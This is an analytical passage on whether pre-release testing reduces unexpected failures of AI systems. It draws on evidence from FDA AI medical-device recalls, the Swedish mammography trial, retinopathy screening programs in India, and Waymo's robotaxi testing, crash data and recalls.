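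Kalra and Groves made this argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In nearly all the futures they simulated, the earlier release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

The basic trade-off is simple. Let h be the yearly deaths under the existing arrangement, r₀ the yearly deaths with the new system as it is now, and r₁ the lower number after more testing and repair. Suppose the extra work takes T years. If the developer releases the system now and improves it in use, it will reach r₁ later, after T + H years. Waiting saves lives overall only if

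H × (r₀ − r₁) > T × (h − r₀)

For example, suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year in a city, the cars would cause 90 now, and a year of further testing would reduce that to 80. Waiting for that testing would mean 10 more deaths, so it is worthwhile only if cars already in use would take over a year longer than testing to reach 80. If the developer learns as quickly from use as from testing, H is zero and waiting is a mistake.

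The argument depends on the new system being safer. If the cars would cause 110 deaths a year, waiting saves lives from the first day. A developer cannot easily tell these situations apart, for the reasons given under the second premise. A fleet with a death rate 10 percent below the human rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would have to drive about 25 billion miles to have even a 50 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer. So a rule that permits release at 10 percent safer is sensible in principle, but nobody could apply it to deaths by road testing alone. A regulator would also have to rely on less serious crashes, simulation or judgement.

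The formula also leaves out some drawbacks. A bad early accident might turn the public against a technology that would have saved many lives later. The new system may also harm people whom the old one would not have harmed.

A separate objection to long testing is that some failures appear only in use. The developers of the prostate cancer tool described earlier found hazards after doctors had started using it. Once testers have found all the failures their methods can detect, another year of the same tests delays the system's benefits without making unexpected failures less likely.

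### What staged release can buy

In a staged release, the developer tries to learn from use while few people are at risk. Suppose a program has an unknown fault that harms one patient in 10,000. If hospitals use it a million times a month and the developer takes a month to notice and withdraw it, the fault will harm about 100 people. If the developer starts with a small group, notices the first case at once and stops, the fault will harm one person. But that group would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including a case. If monitoring is poor and staff recognise only one case in five, the fault will harm five patients on average before anyone reacts.

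This is often a good tradeoff, and it addresses both sides of the argument about delay, because some people benefit early while the developer collects evidence it could not get in a laboratory. Schmidt and Guertin recommend a military version in which front-line units test small, reversible updates alongside proven equipment.

Fielding a system in stages is a poor choice when a single failure would be intolerable, as with a weapon that could start a war by firing at the wrong aircraft. It also works poorly when harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. Interval cancers can take up to two years to come to light, so a clinic that expands its use of a program after three good months has learned little about the cancers the program misses.

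The first users may be unrepresentative as well. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial probably have more enthusiastic staff and better equipment than those that join later. In war, an enemy who discovers a weakness in a few experimental drones has good reason not to exploit it until there are thousands of them. Some failures appear only at a large scale. For example, drones that work well in pairs can overload their radio network in a swarm.

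Finally, the developer must be able to reverse a release. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model ran on servers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for download cannot do this, because copies will remain in use even if problems appear in the first month.

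## Evidence from medical devices

Each of the four premises holds only partly, so we need evidence about outcomes to know whether testing reduces unexpected failures. Medicine allows an unusually direct check, because the FDA has authorised hundreds of AI devices, some with clinical evidence and some without, and recalls are public. Researchers can see whether the devices with less evidence were recalled more often.

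The evidence is uneven because US rules do not require the same testing for every device. Most devices go on sale through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the new device on patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the predicate may not have had rigorous clinical testing either, so small risks can accumulate from one generation of devices to the next. Devices that pose a substantial risk of illness or injury typically need premarket approval, which is much more demanding.

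*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examines the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The agency had cleared 877 of them through the 510(k) process. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that 218 had no such study, and did not mention the subject for the other 180.

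About half of the reported studies had no stated design. Of the rest, 193 used existing records, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, and only 12 were randomised trials. Just 29 percent of all the reported studies gave information by sex and 23 percent by age.

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) defines a recall as a manufacturer's voluntary action to correct a device or remove it from the market. In a Class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death, while a Class II recall generally involves temporary or reversible harm. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that manufacturers of all kinds of medical device began between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024.

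### Two studies of recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), in 182 recall events. There were more events than devices because some devices had many recalls and one underlying problem could produce several events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

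About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. We would expect this if devices were going on sale with faults that more testing could have found. However, companies may also watch a product most closely when it is new.

Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number never recalled. If 4 percent of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10 percent of the others were recalled. The estimate adjusts for medical specialty, type of company, and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020 or later.

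Ren and colleagues followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 15 months after authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Documents state there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study therefore had three times the recall rate of devices with one. Ren and colleagues then estimated the risk of recall over time, adjusting for more than 30 other characteristics, and found a smaller difference. For a typical device, a piece of radiology equipment with built-in software and no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.91 percent without a clinical study, about a third higher than the 3.69 percent with one.

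The estimates are also very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 1.63 to 16.81 percent without a study and 1.15 to 12.67 percent with one. The overlap does not by itself show that there is no difference, because much of the width comes from uncertainty about how often such devices have recalls at all, which affects both figures equally. The hazard ratio, which compares two groups' recall rates at any given time, is a better guide. For devices whose documents did not mention a study, it was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none.

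### Why the gap shrinks

Much of the raw difference probably comes from hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1 percent of standalone programs. After adjustment, the combined devices still had more than four times the hazard of recall. A manufacturer can recall an MRI scanner with a learned model for faults in its magnet, table or cables, and a clinical study of the model would not prevent those faults.

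Hardware could account for the whole gap. If 57 percent of the devices without a clinical study were combined devices, compared with 5 percent of those with one, the raw recall rates would be as observed even if clinical studies made no difference. The real split is unlikely to be that extreme, but a milder one would explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may be one reason their estimate is so much higher.

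The adjusted figure may also be too low. With 43 recalls and over 30 characteristics, an ordinary statistical model would produce many chance patterns, so Ren and colleagues used a method that pulls weakly supported effects towards zero. This precaution is sensible, but it also shrinks real effects of modest size.

The study also adjusted for the kinds of problem reported with each device after it went on sale. If better testing prevents recalls by preventing those problems, the adjustment removes some of the benefit that the study was meant to measure. Similarly, a study of whether seat belts save lives would miss some of their benefit if it compared only people with equally bad injuries.

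### Problems of use

Ren and colleagues also looked at reports and safety notices about the devices. Among the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reported problems of use, which include failing to use the software as the manufacturer expected. Another common category was problems with the software's operation, reported for 11, followed by wrong or unexpected output, reported for 10. (One device could be in several categories.)

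They suggested that problems of use may arise when hospitals use a device outside its original setting. Testing on stored images would miss many such problems because it involves no users.

The ranking is weak evidence, though. A difference between 12 devices and 11 means very little, and across all 903 devices, software problems were more widespread than problems of use. The categories also show only that someone had reported that kind of problem with the device, and the problem may not have led to the recall.

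### Whether testing explains the difference

A public summary may omit a study that the manufacturer carried out. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full application to the FDA often runs to hundreds of pages, while the public summaries average about 11. Devices whose documents did not mention a study had almost the same recall rate as those whose documents ruled one out. Perhaps most of the devices with no study mentioned did not have one. But companies that write poor summaries may also have other bad habits that lead to recalls.

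Manufacturers of devices without a clinical study may still have tested the software on stored data, checked the device's electrical safety, or compared its measurements with those of the predicate device. The recall studies therefore compare devices with and without one kind of testing, and provide little evidence about the value of testing in general.

Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors might be pressing these companies to launch products too quickly. A simpler explanation is that large companies have more units in use and more staff to investigate complaints. The study adjusted for whether a company was publicly traded, but not for how many units of each device were in use.

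A study by Li and colleagues helps check whether testing itself reduces failures. They used a language model to extract information from the summaries of 1,227 AI devices and linked it to adverse event reports. At any given time, devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had 0.43 times the rate of first reports of devices whose summaries did not (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.75). This appears to support testing strongly.

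But the rate was lower for almost every kind of problem, including software problems (0.39 times as high) and hardware problems (0.48 times as high). Clinical testing of an image-reading program should do little to prevent a broken ultrasound probe, so the similar figures suggest that the tested devices differed from the others in some other way, such as having more careful makers. A clinical study can also expose some hardware faults, so the similarity does not rule out a real effect on software. The language model's labels for clinical testing matched those of human readers only 81 percent of the time, which would tend to obscure any true difference.

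Li and colleagues found no sign that testing the doctor and the device together reduced problems of use, although such tests ought to help with them. The rate of reports about human error was 1.37 times as high for devices tested this way as for those that were not, but the interval, 0.58 to 3.2, includes a substantial benefit.

Differences between devices can also make testing look harmful. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices, mostly implants, that had gone through premarket approval. It did not focus on AI. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reported that 35 percent of these devices had a serious recall, compared with about 5 percent of AI devices that had a recall of any kind. The better-tested group had far more recalls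 because regulators demand the most evidence for the most dangerous products.

Within that high-risk group, Mooghali and colleagues found few consistent links between pre-approval evidence and later recalls. One exception supports the value of good testing. Class I recalls affected 33 percent of devices whose main study had no comparison group, but only 6 percent of those whose main study had a comparison group treated at the same time. The paper also shows that trials can miss many problems. Most recalls had causes that dated from before approval, but the main trials typically lasted six to nine months, and the median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

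#### What the recalls were for

A recall is also an imperfect sign of an unexpected failure. In their study of 691 devices, described earlier, Lin and colleagues listed an example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices. They include:

- a low battery life
- lubricating grease that left false marks on head scans
- a probe handle that might crack
- images that could appear flipped, so that a doctor might treat the wrong side
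- software that might bring up another patient's scan for comparison

About three-quarters of the recalls involved software, but most of the software faults could have occurred in a program with no learned model. Only one of the 40 examples plainly involved a detector that missed too many cases (low sensitivity). One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls, which is a good reason to count devices rather than recalls.

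Recall data includes many failures unrelated to the learned model, but the more serious problem is that it leaves out many that are related. A program can miss far more cases than its developer predicted, as the Epic sepsis model did, without ever being recalled. Manufacturers can also fix a fault through an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues could not count unless the company labelled it a recall.

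All three studies of AI devices found fewer later problems in devices with reported clinical testing, as the claim predicts. But the same pattern would appear if careful companies both test more and make better products, and the studies cannot separate these explanations. Restricting the comparison to standalone software would remove most of the hardware problem, but Ren and colleagues had only 14 such programs that were recalled, too few for a precise answer.

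### The Swedish mammography trial

A different approach is to follow one product from testing into real use. MASAI, Sweden's randomised trial of AI in breast screening, makes this possible for version 1.7 of Transpara, the mammogram-scoring program described earlier.

Researchers had already tested such programs on stored mammograms, including those of women with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a program on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had such a cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the program gave its top score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, or 40 percent. In the larger Norwegian comparison described earlier, version 1.7 of Transpara gave its top score to 45 percent of interval cancers.

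These figures might suggest that AI could prevent 40 percent or more of interval cancers. The trial tested what happened when radiologists used it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, the AI program sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, with the program's help in both cases.

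| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and the upper bound of 18 percent was just within that limit. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. It appeared across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive ones.

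The reduction was much smaller than tests on stored images might have led people to expect. One reason is that a high score does not always lead a radiologist to order further tests. Version 1.7 gave its top score to about a tenth of the women in the Norwegian comparison, and nearly all of that tenth were healthy, so radiologists have to dismiss most of its warnings. The Swedish programme also used the AI to save work, by having one reader instead of two check many of the mammograms. The tests on stored images showed which cancers the program ranked as suspicious but did not measure how staff would respond to the rankings.

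The benefit to patients may be smaller than the rise in sensitivity suggests. If screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers and left 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it must have found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by the same calculation. AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, the interval cancers in the AI group were also less often large or aggressive.

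The tests on stored images correctly indicated that the program was good enough to try, though they predicted the direction of the later result better than its size. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an early check of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with the same rate of false positives in both groups.

### A retinopathy program in India

ARDA, Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, allows a comparison over a longer period. Aravind Eye Hospitals in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have used it to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports how the program performed on a random sample of 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each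 patient's image.

They compared the results with earlier tests, including one that Rajan, Wu and colleagues carried out at Aravind and another Indian eye centre (*Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2019).

| Setting | Sample | What the program had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Indian eye centres, 2019 | 3,049 patients | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 89–93% | 92–98% |
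| Thai screening programme, 2022 | 7,651 images | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in Tamil Nadu | 4,537 patients | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The program did about as well in routine use as in the tests. Brant and colleagues found 146 patients with severe retinopathy, and the program referred all of them, because it rated even the ones it got wrong as at least moderate. The rule of three divides three by the number of cases without a failure, so this result supports a claim that the program misses fewer than about 2 percent of severe cases. That is good but weaker than the 0 percent they reported. The program did fail to refer 3.7 percent of patients with sight-threatening disease, a broader category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

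Several features of the study may have made the program look better than it was. Brant and colleagues included only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The accuracy figures also leave out images that were too poor to grade. ARDA rejected 21 percent of all images and about a third of those from people over 60, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13 percent overall. Clinics referred these patients to a specialist, so the rejections were safe, but they added to the specialists' work. The study also came from people at Google, its partner company Verily and the hospital, all of which had an interest in a good result.

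Even so, the earlier tests predicted later performance fairly well, probably because they resembled the field so closely. The 2019 test included patients from the same hospital group and a camera model that the group's clinics later used. The study cannot show how the program would have performed without those tests, because no similar clinics adopted it untested.

### The same disease with a different camera

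Another program for the same disease did much worse. Researchers at the Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed it on hospital images, which trained staff took with fixed cameras after widening the patients' pupils with drops. Zeiss, an optical equipment maker, sells it as VISUHEALTH-AI DR. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, field workers went house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 11,199 people with handheld cameras, without widening their pupils.

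The program identified only 63 percent of the eyes that needed a referral. It may have classed some of the others as impossible to grade rather than healthy, which would be less dangerous. Only 30 percent of its referrals were correct.

This is a clear example of distribution shift. A tester who knew about the change of camera could have predicted some loss of accuracy, but probably not how much. More testing on the original hospital images would not have helped, because they were unlike the new camera's images. The procedure for taking the photographs may have mattered as much as the algorithm. ARDA's clinics also began with undilated eyes, but their staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils if none was usable.

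Local testing can expose such a problem before a system is fielded. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a test of several algorithms intended for Indian public clinics. Their sensitivity ranged from 60 to 98 percent and their specificity from 14 to 96 percent. The best overall found only 68 percent of cases, well below the 85 percent benchmark the FDA had set for a rival product's trial. A clinic that bought one of these programs on its reputation could have been surprised by how poorly it performed. The test gave officials a chance to reject it or look for a better one.

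### What a randomised trial tests

Testing a program on held-out data can show whether it agrees with the labels on past cases, but a randomised trial can show what happens to patients when staff use it.

In a trial, the program's output changes what people do. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of the program and the radiologists' responses to it, including the effect of replacing two readers with one for most women.

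A trial can also uncover cases missing from the old labels. In a stored mammogram, the known cancers are those that a radiologist found or that later caused symptoms. If the program flags a small tumour that nobody diagnosed, a test on stored mammograms counts it as a false alarm. In a trial, the radiologist can call the woman back and check whether she has cancer.

Finally, randomisation makes the comparison fair. The two groups of Swedish women were screened in the same years and programme, so differences in equipment or general health should affect both equally. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women was a good or bad rate.

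Trials have drawbacks too. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its figures on interval cancers in January 2026, by which time the manufacturer had a newer version with different strengths. Its results also come from only one country's screening programme. And because it compared screening with AI to screening without it, it shows whether the software was worth using, but gives only indirect evidence on whether more testing had made it safer.

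To test the claim itself, researchers would have to randomise the testing. Recalls are not a feasible outcome for such a trial. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 4.91 and 3.69 percent would require about 4,300 devices in each group, or more than six times as many in total as all the AI devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A better trial would use a program that many hospitals are about to adopt, and randomly assign half of them to test it on their own patients first and adjust or reject it accordingly. Researchers would then compare how many cases each group misses. A single hospital can supply hundreds of cases a year, so a few dozen hospitals might be enough.

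## Evidence from self-driving vehicles

The studies of medical recalls could not adjust for how much hospitals used each device. Adjusting for use is easier with self-driving cars, because US operators must report their crashes and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, runs taxis without human drivers ("robotaxis") in several US cities. It has also described its testing in some detail, so outsiders can compare that testing with what happened afterwards.

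### What Waymo did before removing the driver

When Waymo enters a new area, people drive the cars first, then software drives with a trained operator ready to take over, and finally the cars run without a human driver, starting on a small scale. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reported that by September 2020 the cars had driven over 20 million miles under software control, only 74,000 of them without a human driver. The total was less than a tenth of the 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death to show a death rate no worse than human drivers', so Waymo had to rely on other evidence too.

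Much of this evidence came from simulated deployments, which estimate how often the cars would crash if they drove in a given area without a human operator. In one kind, engineers run new software on recordings of past drives, which lets them cover millions of miles a day. In the other, the software drives a real car, and whenever the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the operator hadn't. This simulation supplies some of the consequences that silent running leaves out, but its results still depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

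Waymo also tests how its cars respond when someone else does something dangerous, such as jumping from the back of a delivery lorry into the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo simulated over 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. To pass, the software had to avoid both collisions and serious injuries about as well as the model or better in each group of similar scenarios, and it did. To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with dummies, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track.

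Waymo then compared the scenarios with 419 cases from the road in which an operator had taken over and simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have collided. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases (25 percent), many of which involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added new scenarios as a result. Few developers have published such a direct measure of what their tests missed in the field, and supervised driving exposed the gap while a person could still prevent a crash. But adding the missing scenarios does not show how many others remain. The scenarios are also not weighted by how common they are, so the results do not estimate a crash rate.

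The results feed into a safety case. Waymo (2023) described its goal as showing an "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Waymo (2025) said it uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether a release is ready. According to the company's statement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), these criteria cover driving performance, known risks and monitoring for new ones, and no single measure is sufficient.

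Each software update needs its own release decision, which helps with the third premise, that the tested system is the one that operates. These decisions still take judgement. For example, Kusano and colleagues describe a new version that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios. Engineers found that the new version braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo did no further testing of this difference because the new version still met the criteria. The explanation is plausible, but the people who accepted it worked for Waymo, which wanted to launch the new version.

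### The crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
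| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to compare them reliably.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the crash reports that all operators of driverless technology filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. After duplicates and incidents that did not qualify were removed, 736 crashes remained. Many were trivial, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person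 would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars without a human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
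| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate. The data on cyclists are too sparse to show much, but Waymo's larger and more recent record has 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Rear-end crashes have been harder to reduce and account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The IIHS data suggest that the other driver usually runs into the Waymo car.

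#### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of the benefit depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their area included Oakland and other places outside the city. Their rate for Waymo was also lower, at 0.31 compared with 0.67 in Waymo's analysis, partly because they left out Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report. The two analyses also cover different years.

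The human rates used in the two comparisons differ fivefold, but Waymo's rate was lower in both, by 90 percent and 76 percent. The evidence is weaker for San Francisco crashes of all severities, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent. Because Waymo had just 25 crashes there, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they are appropriate for testing whether robotaxis make the roads safer than they are today, but beating them does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. The age of the cars explains very little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers in general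 and 86 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

#### The limits of company data

Even the independent analysis depends on company data, because Waymo supplies the mileage and operators write the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions in these reports. Data on where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the descriptions. It also classified nearly half of the crashes for which a police agency was named as too minor to report, almost always because the description didn't mention the police. Anyone relying on the descriptions alone would tend to underestimate both the severity of crashes and the self-driving car's part in them.

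Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. A smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven crashes injured someone, and Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of that difference. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. Empty cars therefore inflate the reduction in injuries but cannot fully explain Waymo's safety record.

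Neither comparison includes motorways. Waymo had driven few miles on them, so its crash record is evidence only about ordinary streets.

### Surprises after extensive testing

#### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her along the road. Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably added to her injuries. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

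Cruise had also run its cars with human supervisors, but a supervised car is very unlikely to encounter this sequence of events. Scenario tests can miss it too. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, for instance, measure whether a car hits someone and how badly it is likely to injure them, so the car's behaviour after a collision needs a separate test. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions but was terrible after this one. The first premise failed because the tests did not prepare the car for what it met in the field.

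Federal regulators later reached a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. The fourth premise, that results decide a system's release, depends on the people with power to stop a fleet knowing what happened. A company that withholds details of a crash can keep a dangerous system on the road for longer.

#### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025. The recall affected 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). No collisions had been reported.

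This situation was foreseeable. Webb and colleagues had written five years earlier that Waymo's tests covered the road rules relevant to each area, including ones that drivers seldom encounter. Either the school bus tests did not include the conditions that caused the failures, in which case the first premise failed, or there were too few tests to expose an occasional mistake, in which case the second did. It is not clear from Waymo's public descriptions of its testing which of these happened.

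The repair did not solve the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, reports that the federal road safety regulator began examining the recall on 6 November 2026. The regulator said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the fleet was growing quickly and even a much lower rate could produce more violations in total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove another 100 million in the following six months. But the violations continued. Waymo's procedures also required approval of the corrected software before release, so the testing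 of the repair missed the problem a second time.

#### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind.

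The cars could therefore handle a dead traffic light, and a test with one car at one junction would probably have gone well. The failure occurred because hundreds of cars needed the same few remote staff at the same time, a version of the shared-cause problem described earlier. The first premise failed for the fleet, since tests of individual cars did not resemble a citywide emergency. A simulation of the whole service, including its remote staff, might have revealed the shortage.

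#### Closed roads and police signals in 2026

Waymo's cars failed in further unexpected ways after the company expanded onto freeways. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

A similar problem appeared that autumn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said three Waymo cars had separately driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, from The Machine Record, reports that the DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Days later Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes, for which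 it was still developing a remedy, and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the second fault was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said nobody had reported a collision or injury linked to the closed lanes.

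The 2022 collision-avoidance tests for San Francisco covered streets with speed limits up to 30 miles an hour and no freeways. Waymo would have needed new tests before expanding, and whatever testing it did failed to represent the ways that road crews close a lane, so the first premise failed again. The fourth premise held only partly. Waymo had known since at least June that its cars could drive past closures. A developer can respond to such a finding by narrowing the operating domain until a repair is ready, but in November the state narrowed it instead.

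Most of these failures would not appear in the crash tables, because a robotaxi can pass a school bus, block a junction or enter a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's collision record is therefore compatible with repeated unexpected failures of other kinds. The driverless cars have also had more trouble with temporary instructions from people, such as a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand, than their crash rate would suggest.

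### Comparing developers

If testing prevents failures, developers that test more should have better safety records, other things being equal. Nobody has been able to make this comparison properly. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox that were serious enough to report to the police, including crashes with a human supervisor. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies don't have to disclose their mileage and only Waymo does. Zoox's low count could therefore reflect safer driving or fewer miles driven.

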